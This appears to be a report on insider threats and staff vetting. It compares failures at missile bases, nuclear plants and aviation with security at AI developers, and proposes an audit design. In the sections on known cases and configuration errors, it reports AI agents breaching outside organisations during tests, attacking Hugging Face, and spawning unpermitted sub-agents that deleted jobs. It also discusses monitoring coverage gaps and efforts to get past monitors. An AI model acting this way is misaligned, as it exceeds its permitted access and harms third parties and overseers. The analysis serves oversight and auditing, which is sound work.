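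The Air Force replied that punishments were falling and that it had much larger surveys, with more than 3,500 and 7,000 participants. A spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that morale at the missile wings was comparable to the Air Force average (*Missileer Burnout?*, 2013). Thirteen officers are a small sample, but RAND had looked at recent results from the same kinds of survey. It reported that some aspects of morale were below average and that the written comments repeated many of the old complaints.

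The public learned of the study because someone told the Associated Press about it in May 2013. The Air Force released an outline that November, after repeated inquiries and a freedom of information request. The full report, by Hardison and colleagues, has a 2014 copyright, but RAND's web page dates its publication to December 2015.

### The Force Improvement Program

After the cheating case, the Air Force sought the views of far more people through the Force Improvement Program, launched in February 2014. Junior airmen and officers interviewed their peers and wrote recommendations. The 69-person team included submariners and bomber crews from outside the missile force. According to the U.S. Air Force, the team collected nearly 2,000 surveys and interviewed 835 people. Their work and the cheating investigation together produced nearly 400 action items.

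The proposals went directly to Lieutenant General Wilson, who could approve many of them himself. This was probably as important as the sample size, because the missile force had answered surveys before. After a 2009 survey, planners recommended extra pay and a medal for nuclear duty. The Air Force changed some assignment rules but adopted none of the other recommendations at the time.

This time the Air Force paid for changes. A year later, Lowther reported that it had shifted $160 million to the missile mission, bought 95 four-wheel-drive trucks and funded more than 700 extra posts in the missile force. It had also begun to deep-clean the launch capsules, apparently for the first time since they were built. He wrote that 98 percent of the programme's recommendations "have been or are being implemented".

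That figure combines finished work with work that had barely started, and the programme did not examine misconduct. New trucks are evidence that leaders had listened, but not that crews had become more honest or less exhausted. In their prepared remarks at the March 2014 briefing, officials gave the number of surveys but not the answers, so outsiders could not check RAND's small sample against the larger one. RAND had recommended a large, recurring survey to track opinion over time. The Air Force would have had to ask the same questions every year to find out whether burnout had fallen.

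### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Whistleblowers can name a specific offence, which people in a focus group rarely do, but they take a bigger risk. In March 2007, a former security manager wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant owned by Exelon and guarded by a contractor, Wackenhut. He wrote on behalf of guards who, he said, feared retaliation. He reported that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were taking naps of 10 minutes or more, and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He suggested hidden cameras in the guard towers and in the staging area, where guards wait between duties. He also asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

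The NRC kept the letter secret but passed the letter's main concerns to Exelon on 30 April and asked the company to investigate. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, NRC staff left out the detail about colleagues waking each other and the suggestion to watch the staging area. Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that was later filmed, and never visited the staging area. They reported that they could not substantiate the concerns. The NRC called the plant to clarify how the radio checks worked, and closed the file on 22 August.

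Nineteen days later, a television reporter told the NRC that he had a video. A guard had filmed colleagues on four occasions between March and August, and the footage showed ten inattentive guards from one team in the staging area. The reporter at first refused to give details, but NRC staff still treated the matter that day as potentially serious. The inspector general found this inconsistent with the staff's response in March to a much more detailed letter.

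Ordinary inspection had also missed the problem. An NRC team began a security inspection at the plant on the day the agency wrote to Exelon. The inspectors visited three guard towers and found nobody asleep, according to NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008). Nobody had changed the inspection plan to take account of the letter. Inspectors caught inattentive guards at two other plants in 2007, but at Peach Bottom the staging area was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view inside, so even a supervisor could not look in unannounced.

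The NRC's review team doubted that a more thorough inquiry would have changed the outcome. Guards denied knowing about the sleeping even when NRC inspectors interviewed them after the video had surfaced, which gives this view some support. But the former manager told the inspector general that he could have named guards willing to confirm his account if somebody had called him. The agency had respected his request for no contact, partly to avoid discouraging other whistleblowers. It could have written to him or called him without exposing him to Exelon, and he was its most promising lead.

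NRC staff had also discounted the letter because earlier complaints about tired or sleeping guards had not been substantiated. One engineer asked how many times the agency should review the same claims. The question is understandable from an office that held about 350 meetings on allegations that year, but "unsubstantiated" only means that nobody confirmed the claim. If guards hear visitors coming and deny everything in interviews, investigators will fail to confirm a true claim about as often as a false one. The letter had warned the NRC that its night visits and interviews did not work for these reasons.

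POGO, a watchdog group, objected that a plant operator has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management. The NRC's rules encouraged staff to refer as many allegations as possible to operators, but not allegations against an operator's management. The inspector general judged that two of the letter's three concerns were allegations against management. The NRC defended its referrals on the grounds that operators are responsible for their plants, have quick access to people and records, and can look into more complaints than the agency could. That argument is reasonable for a complaint about a faulty radio, but weak when the complaint is that managers already know about a problem and are doing nothing.

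Exelon dropped Wackenhut and took over the plant's security. The NRC concluded that the lapses had weakened part of the plant's defences but had not significantly degraded its overall security. It later proposed a $65,000 fine, which Exelon agreed to pay, according to Fox News' *Sleeping guards lead to 65G fine for nuclear plant operator*. In a letter that November, NRC chairman Klein (2007) wrote that inspectors at every American plant were now making random, unannounced visits to guard posts.

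### Reporting mistakes without punishment in aviation

People in American aviation have a reason to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A crew from another airline had nearly done the same six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976 through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

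A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone them for more detail. The analysts then date-stamp the part of the form with the person's name, return it, and keep no record of who wrote the report. They warn the industry about urgent hazards and add reports, without names, to a public database. NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a licence, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement.

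If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller, the pilot can usually avoid a fine or suspension by producing the stamped slip, although the FAA can still record the violation. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within ten days and have no other violation on record in the past five years.

The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA also won't waive a penalty for a violation that was deliberate or that shows a lack of competence or qualification. Under similar rules, a guard who nodded off despite trying to stay awake could report it without being penalized. The rules would not have protected a guard who arranged for colleagues to wake him, or launch officers who shared exam answers.

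These exclusions are sensible, since otherwise people could break rules on purpose and file a form afterwards. But they mean the scheme is much better at finding confusing procedures and tired crews than dishonest people. Because names are removed, nobody can use the reports to decide whether a particular person should keep a sensitive post. An organisation that copies this system would need a separate way for people to report deliberate misconduct.

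### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports an organisation receives is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a unit has 40 incidents in a year and its members report 10 percent of them, which makes four reports. The next year, after a new commander promises not to punish honest mistakes, there are 20 incidents and members report half of them. Reports have risen from four to ten, although incidents have halved. If a manager punished the unit for the increase, members would report a smaller share of incidents, and the number of reports would soon fall back to four.

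RAND made a similar point about sexual assault in the missile force, where a high number of reports might mean that a base had made it safe to come forward. In January 2008, the NRC (2008) announced that it had recently found inattentive guards at a handful of plants. This was more likely because people had started looking than because guards across the country had suddenly become less attentive.

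The people who report are also an unrepresentative sample. A pilot has most to gain from filing a form when a controller has noticed the mistake, so NASA probably receives fewer reports of errors that nobody else noticed. NASA warns users not to treat its report counts as rates. Whistleblowers often have a grievance. The Peach Bottom manager who reported sleeping guards may have had one, since he had earlier complained of retaliation. A grievance is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false.

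Fear of retaliation is even harder to measure, because people who feel it may be afraid to admit it. Six NRC inspectors later returned to Peach Bottom to ask whether security staff felt comfortable reporting problems, and an agency spokeswoman said they made no further "alarming" discoveries, according to the Washington Examiner's *No more "alarming" safety issues at Peach Bottom, feds report*. This is only mildly reassuring, because guards at the plant had denied knowing about the sleeping when the NRC interviewed them the previous autumn.

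Comparing reports with other records is a better check, and it can also give a rough estimate of how much goes unreported. Suppose a unit receives 30 reports in a year, and an auditor searching medical, police and computer records finds 20 incidents, five of which had been reported. People then seem to report about a quarter of incidents, so 30 reports suggest roughly 120 incidents. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier both to report and to find. If the auditor repeats the search a year later and finds that people had reported half of the incidents, a rise in reports probably comes from better reporting rather than more incidents.

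## How AI developers' staff and security are checked today

AI developers publish very little about how they decide which staff to trust, though they publish a good deal about how they limit what staff can access. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Most of the embarrassing details below are therefore about Anthropic, but its rivals may have just as many.

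### What developers claim

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on model weights. A second employee has to approve any request for access. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and only approved company devices can connect to the systems that hold weights. The network limits how fast data can leave. Weights run to several terabytes, so stealing them would take a long time or require a conspicuously large transfer.

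Anthropic had explained the second approval in more detail in May 2025. The employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets another person's permission at the time of the request. A thief therefore needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, as in a missile capsule. The permission expires automatically.

The careless colleague is probably easier to find. The February report describes a similar check, in which Anthropic's coding agent asks an employee for approval before running an unfamiliar command. Hardly any of these commands are malicious, so staff have become less cautious, and most staff now approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but anyone who approves them all day could become less cautious too.

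None of the ten controls is a background check, an interview or a rule about fatigue. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry baseline from a body of leading developers, recommends giving staff the least access they need, requiring two administrators for critical tasks, monitoring behaviour and training people to hold one another accountable. Its section on insiders doesn't mention vetting. Developers may well run background checks, as many employers do, but they don't include them among their main security claims. Anthropic reports that everyone who uses its models for classified government work must hold at least a Secret clearance, but its list of controls doesn't require the same of employees who can access the model weights.

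In its safety policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. The figure in May 2025 was 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

### The insiders left out

Anthropic's protections are meant to stop "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and a footnote in the February report defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends only on access, an engineer who works with the weights every day counts as a "sophisticated insider" regardless of her skill.

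The exclusion therefore covers the operators who could most easily steal a model. The controls still apply to them and would probably stop some, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the controls are enough. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, reports that the exclusion was still there in August and that Anthropic said no leading developer could meet the higher standard. The public version of Anthropic's August report also blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the second approval is one of them.

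In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It aims to harden its systems more widely by July 2027. Some dates have moved. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the deadline for working out what extreme security would cost slipped from May to September because the company had moved people to more urgent security work. Moving them was defensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for leaving the old date on the page.

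Existing monitoring mostly looks for misbehaving AI agents, though it could also catch an employee who misuses one. In February it covered at least 10 percent of the coding agent's edits and commands for over 90 percent of employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they handled private user data. By August, according to rud.is, a monitor sampled 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. If the monitor samples requests independently, someone who made 100 harmful requests in that other traffic would have an 18 percent chance of having at least one examined. For ten harmful requests among the most consequential coding-agent actions, the chance would be 94 percent.

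On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### RAND's five levels

Developers and their critics usually describe security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The scale defines each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop. The last column shows what each definition implies for checks on staff, rather than the measures RAND itself lists.

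| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | What this implies for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic care with passwords and devices |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Training against common tricks such as phishing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates or insiders | Tight limits on access, and a programme to detect insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state-level attackers | Vetting and monitoring that could catch a recruited or coerced employee |
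| 5 | Most of those attackers' top-priority operations | The same, against an agency prepared to spend years on one recruit |

RAND's most urgent recommendations included reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about level 3. That looks too high for insider threats, because level 3 is supposed to stop insiders and Anthropic does not claim to stop those with access to the weights. But Anthropic has at least one control that RAND lists at level 4, a rule that only pre-approved software may run on staff computers. A developer can be at level 4 for software and below level 3 for insiders, and a single rating would hide that difference, much as the combined grade at Minot hid the launch crews' lower grade.

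Later proposals have mostly changed who should meet which level. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. Anthropic keeps this recommendation separate from what it promises to do alone. Attack Surface AI would start with models that companies use only internally, since some have no safeguards and few outsiders see them. It would require roughly level 4 for any that pose more risk than the company's best public model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accepts part of this. Its safety framework requires extra security during development for models that reach its highest risk category, even if it never releases them.

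### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Most large developers can show customers two documents from outside auditors. The first is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls in areas such as privacy and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

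The company describes its own system and chooses the controls, and the auditor tests samples. Suppose the company requires a second approval for every request to access the weights, and the auditor picks 25 requests at random and finds that all 25 had one. This is decent evidence that staff follow the rule, although up to 11 percent of all requests could have skipped it. The auditor doesn't learn whether the approvers read the requests, or whether someone can access the weights without a request.

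The second document is a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls and regularly reviews them. The standard lists 93 possible controls, eight of them about people, including screening before employment and duties that continue after someone leaves. The certificate is therefore evidence that an outsider has looked at how a developer screens its staff. But the company decides how thorough the screening is, and can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

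Neither document rates a company on RAND's scale or has to cover the whole company. Both show more about whether a process exists and runs than about whether it would stop a determined employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide controls or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

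Anthropic already held a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate in May 2025. That month it mistakenly began giving contractors access to models without the usual biological weapons filters, and it didn't correct the mistake for eleven months. The auditors didn't necessarily miss anything, because testing those filters wasn't part of their job. But a customer would have been wrong to treat the report and certificate as an assessment of Anthropic's safeguards in general.

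### Which claims an outsider has checked

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most thorough outside checks. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. This test is much better evidence than a certificate because the tester tried to defeat the monitoring rather than just confirm that it existed.

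METR has also read unpublished material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR found the evidence mostly well presented. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Publishing that criticism suggests METR was not just trying to please Anthropic. However, both reviews concern the risks from models and provide little evidence about whether Anthropic vets its engineers well.

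Third parties also audited the design of Anthropic's controls on its model weights before May 2025 and suggested what the company called important improvements, which it didn't list. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted with some regret that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of its risk reports, had not requested one for the August report.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers grant deeper access, they can influence its timing, its scope and what gets published. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for such audits and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

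### What the law requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most specific about staff. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders. The code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased model weights, though a developer may use other measures that achieve the same end. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works and must report the results to the board, but they don't have to hire an outsider for the assessment.

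California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but sets no minimum standard for that protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Under this provision, a company would not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its model if nobody had been hurt.

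The same law protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. A cluster administrator who noticed a suspicious transfer might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation that lets employees ask informally whether something breaches its safety policy, which could help people who are unsure of what they saw.

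New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says the New York, California and EU rules all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of using their own models internally. It suggests giving indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. Confidentiality seems right for details that would help a thief, but it leaves the public with even less information for judging the staff. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and introduces audits from 2028.

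At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court.

### The known cases

In most of the published cases, the organisation failed at least as badly as any individual.

| Case | Time before the company knew | Who failed |
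|---|---|---|
| Google engineer copied trade secrets | About 19 months | The engineer, and Google's monitoring |
| Contractors used an unreleased Anthropic model | Up to several weeks | The contractors, and Anthropic's access controls |
| Contractors worked without biological filters | About 11 months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic and its testing partners |
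| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | Nine days | OpenAI |

The clearest example of an unreliable individual is Linwei Ding, who began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's indictment, Google became suspicious in December 2023, after he uploaded more files from China. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any company material, but didn't mention the files he had copied earlier. The same month, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. Both the badge record and the signed statement depended on the honesty of the people they were meant to check, as did the Army's questions to Bruce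 Ivins.

In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with advanced hacking abilities. Attack Surface AI describes what is probably the same case, a reported breach that month in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took weights or customer data. That speed is to its credit, but the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic found out.

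The contractors in that case broke the rules, but in the larger contractor case, roughly 50,000 people did only what Anthropic had arranged for them to do. They rated and tested models for outside vendors, and from May 2025 to April 2026 they worked without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of anything they would have caught. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out somebody seeking a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Such a person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, whose job is to try to make a model misbehave.

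The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had a model search the saved conversations. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors' red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming ones chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the 62, but the 378 red-teaming conversations could still include about 35 bad ones, and red-teaming was the job in which Anthropic thought a dangerous person could hide. Anthropic thinks real harm is very unlikely, partly because most conversations were short. It also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and warned that it may have other gaps like this one.

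### Configuration errors

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests since April. The partners' environments where the tests ran were set up wrongly, so the models could reach real systems. Anthropic discovered the breaches by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, which it began doing only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. The first organisation affected could not have heard from Anthropic until about three months after the breach. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could now rule out further incidents or whether anyone had warned it beforehand.

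OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July during a test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

These are organisational failures. A person made each configuration error, but even a careful and loyal engineer can make one. For months, neither Anthropic nor its partners checked whether the tests were sealed. Better vetting would not have prevented this. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

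A smaller incident inside Anthropic had a similar cause. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, so it learned about the agents from the damage. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. rud.is reports that new controls would very likely block the same mistake, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on the sensitive clusters.

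## What an audit of staff reliability at an AI developer should test

METR spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring system. An audit of staff reliability would instead test the people who run such systems, including contractors and the managers who can order exceptions. Several groups have already proposed parts of such an audit, mainly rules for vetting staff and limiting their access, but they have written much less about how an outsider could check whether those rules work. An auditor can learn how to do this from past failures in missile units, reactors and factories.

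### Finding everyone who has access

The audit starts with a list of everyone who has privileged access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends keeping up-to-date records of employees' credentials and permissions. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to versions of a model with weaker safety filters. The audit should also compare the list with the systems themselves. This step is an inference from the case of the contractors who used Mythos Preview without Anthropic's knowledge.

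The auditor should make this comparison in both directions. The auditor first checks whether each person on the list still works there and still needs the access. The auditor then exports from the systems every account that can reach sensitive resources, along with the last 90 days of logs, and looks for the person behind each account. This second check finds forgotten accounts, shared passwords and emergency logins that nobody put on the list. The auditor should run the export or watch someone run it, because an administrator with a secret account would leave that account out.

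The list should also include people who have no access today but could request it or order someone else to grant it. Anthropic's security claims exclude some of these people as "sophisticated insiders", so an audit that copied the company's definition would miss them too.

The auditor then sorts people by how much harm they could do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, proposes five sensitivity levels for posts, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of model weights. The developer would review each post's level every year and whenever its duties change. For sampling, the auditor needs only two groups. The high-harm group contains people who could, alone or with one careless colleague, copy weights, switch off safeguards or alter logs. The other contains everyone else with privileged access.

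### Four questions and how to answer them

An auditor needs to know whether the developer cleared each person properly, whether the person can do the job, whether they follow the controls when busy, and whether a colleague would report a breach. The auditor will need more than one method to answer these questions.

An auditor can check whether the developer cleared people properly by comparing a sample of personnel files with the steps and dates in existing proposals. Under the draft standard, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's. At the top two levels, vetters also interview the person and their referees. Rescreening takes place every 18 months at the lowest level, every 13 months at the highest, and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive role. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends repeat checks over time and after a significant change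 in access.

A file can look complete even if a check never took place. The Army had Bruce Ivins's permission to look at his medical history but didn't use it. One inference from that case is that the auditor should phone some of the referees and ask whether anyone called them.

To find out whether people can do their jobs, the auditor has to watch them work. The Frontier Model Forum recommends training staff about insider threats, but training records can be false. Some guards at Oak Ridge signed for training they never received. In a drill, an operator works at her own desk on a copy of the real system. A cluster administrator might get an alarm that data is leaving unusually fast, and have to find the account, cut it off and preserve the logs. An engineer who builds test environments might get one with a hidden route to the internet and have to find it. Someone who sets permissions for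 AI agents might get a description of a task and have to grant only the permissions it needs. The auditor writes down the expected steps and the time limit beforehand.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies regularly test how they respond to incidents, and *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends simulated phishing and social engineering. The recommendation to test individual operators on their own tasks is an inference from reactor licensing and from the badly sealed test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI.

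Someone who does well in a drill may still approve 40 requests in a row the day before a product launch without reading them. The auditor can detect some of this in the logs by checking how long approvers take, whether they speed up late in the day, whether the same two people keep approving each other's requests, and how often staff use the emergency route. But a ten-second approval may be sound if the approver knows the project.

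A better test is to send approvers false requests. The auditor arranges for an employee to request access that the approver should refuse, perhaps because the project has ended or the stated reason makes no sense. Approval gives access only to an empty decoy file, so a wrong approval does no harm. An approver could get a perfect result by refusing everything, so the auditor also counts the legitimate requests that each approver refuses.

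*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, already includes spot checks on employees and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest penetration tests that imitate insiders, including insiders helped by a foreign intelligence service. The proposal to send false requests in busy weeks is inferred from Anthropic's admission that its staff had become less cautious about approving unfamiliar commands.

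Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also propose compulsory holidays and rotation of duties for developers that face state attackers, because irregularities may surface when someone else does the work. An auditor can check the logs for people who haven't spent two consecutive weeks away from their privileged account in the past year.

To learn whether staff would report a colleague's breach, an auditor has to ask them in confidence. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the evidence auditors should have. RAND's focus groups at missile bases suggest that these interviews should be one-on-one, since participants complained about burnout but didn't mention the cheating. The interviewer asks about specific events, because answers to hypothetical questions mostly show whether people know the rule. For example, the interviewer might ask about the last time a colleague shared a password,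 whom the interviewee told, and what happened next.

Junior staff and contractors may not know whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to report anything. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* calls on companies to state this explicitly. The auditor can test whether the message is clear by asking a new contractor to find the reporting channel and explain what she may say there. The auditor also searches the logs for breaches that colleagues must have noticed and counts how many were reported.

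### Sample sizes and dates for one developer

Suppose that a developer has 2,000 staff and 500 privileged access grants. AI agents and other automated accounts hold 60 of the grants, and 240 people hold the other 440. Forty of these people are contractors, and 60 of the 240 are in the high-harm group. A year's audit could look like this.

| Check | Amount | Existing proposal | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
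| Access grants | All 500, plus any others found in the systems | Up-to-date access records (Frontier Model Forum) | Comparison with system logs |
| Personnel files | All 60 in the high-harm group and 50 of the other 180 | Screening steps and intervals (Thiergart and colleagues) | Calls to referees |
| Drills | 30 people from each group | Tests of incident response (Frontier Model Forum) | Drills for individual operators |
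| False requests | 60, half of them in busy weeks | Spot checks (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | Requests that approvers should refuse |
| Surprise visits | A 10 percent chance every week | Spot checks (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | Random dates |
| Interviews | 30 employees and 10 contractors | Staff interviews (Brundage and colleagues) | One person at a time |

The auditor reads every file in the high-harm group because one badly vetted custodian could be enough to lose a model. For the other 180 people, a random sample is enough. If nine of their files were faulty, an auditor who read 50 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

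The other sample sizes come from the same formulas for random checks. If all 60 people pass their drills, up to four people in the high-harm group and 15 in the other could still be unable to do the task. If approvers refuse all 60 false requests, they probably approve fewer than 5 percent of such requests in general. The auditor has to spread the requests over many approvers, because 60 refusals by one careful person would be weak evidence about the rest.

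The interviews are less certain because people may keep quiet. Suppose that 24 of the 240 have seen a serious breach that nobody reported, and that half of them would admit it to an interviewer. Forty interviews would have about an 89 percent chance of including at least one person willing to talk. If only a quarter would admit it, the chance drops to about 67 percent.

Each Monday, the auditors draw at random to decide whether to make a surprise visit that week, with the odds set to give about five visits a year. On each visit, two auditors choose ten privileged sessions in progress and ask the operators to show which approval covers their work. One executive outside the audited teams can confirm who the auditors are, and an operator who opens a sensitive system for them without checking their identity fails the test.

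The 60 grants held by AI agents and automated accounts need a different check, because an auditor can't check an agent's references. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out that most American government rules on insiders refer to "a person", so they may not cover an AI model with the same access. The audit therefore has to find the person answerable for each permission. The auditor asks who approved the access, who reviews how the agent uses it and who can revoke it, then watches the person who can revoke it do so on a test copy. If the person answerable has left or doesn't know the permission exists, the developer should withdraw it until somebody accepts responsibility. Maheshwari and colleagues would also ask whether a model can raise its own level of access and how much of its code goes into use without human review. If an agent can start other agents, as one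 did on Anthropic's sensitive cluster, the auditor has to trace the permissions through each agent in the chain, because the employee who started the first may not know what the last can do.

### Failures that decide the result

The auditor should report a separate result for each of the four questions, so that good paperwork can't make up for careless approvals in the way that cooks and facility managers made up for launch crews at Minot. A few failures should also fail the whole audit, whatever the other results:

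- An account that nobody can trace to a responsible person can reach the weights.
- One person can copy the weights or switch off the logs without anyone else's approval.
- Managers punished someone for reporting a serious breach, or ignored the report.
- Somebody leaked the test material or altered records for the audit.

The list is short because a wing commander who can fail an inspection over a vehicle's tyre pressure will spend his time checking tyres. Auditors should record an expired form in their findings, but it shouldn't decide the result.

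The auditor should decide in advance how to treat borderline results. For example, if approvers grant one of the 60 false requests, the auditor could send another 60 and pass the developer on this question only if approvers refuse them all. The developer would fail if approvers granted two or more in the first round.

The second round is fairer to careful staff and makes the test only slightly less strict. If approvers wrongly grant 1 percent of such requests, the developer passes 55 percent of the time with one round and 73 percent of the time when a second is allowed. If they wrongly grant 5 percent, the second round raises the pass rate only from 4.6 to 5.3 percent.

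An operator who narrowly fails a drill should try a different scenario with another examiner within two weeks, and work with a colleague on sensitive tasks until then. Both results stay on record. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. For example, the developer could have five working days to prove that a vetter did call a referee, using only evidence from before the audit. A fault that staff fix while the auditor watches still counts, as it did in the Navy's statistics.

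A pass should lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose for findings, rather than always last for a fixed term. For this developer, that could be when a quarter of the high-harm group has changed, when the weights move to a new cluster or after a serious incident.

### Keeping people from working to the test

Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria to be hard to game. The suggestions here for achieving that are mostly inferred from the cheating cases. At Charleston, five versions of an exam circulated for at least seven years, so the auditor should write new drills every year and keep them from the managers of the people who will take them. The auditor can also use old drills to detect leaks. Suppose 60 people are drilled, with 30 chosen at random to get a scenario from last year and the other 30 given a new one of similar difficulty. If 27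 pass the old one and only 18 pass the new one, somebody has probably leaked the answers, since luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50.

Managers should learn only whether someone may keep their access or has to retrain first, not the person's score. If a score of 100 helped an engineer get promoted, she would have the same reason to collect test answers as the officers at Malmstrom. The auditor still needs to keep the detailed scores to look for signs of a leak.

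Preparation needs a limit too, or the developer will start holding practice audits. Two hours per person per year seems enough to explain the process and answer questions. The auditor should take records directly from the systems instead of asking teams to assemble folders, and should ask interviewees how long they spent preparing. If they spent two weeks, the drill results reflect that preparation rather than how staff normally perform.

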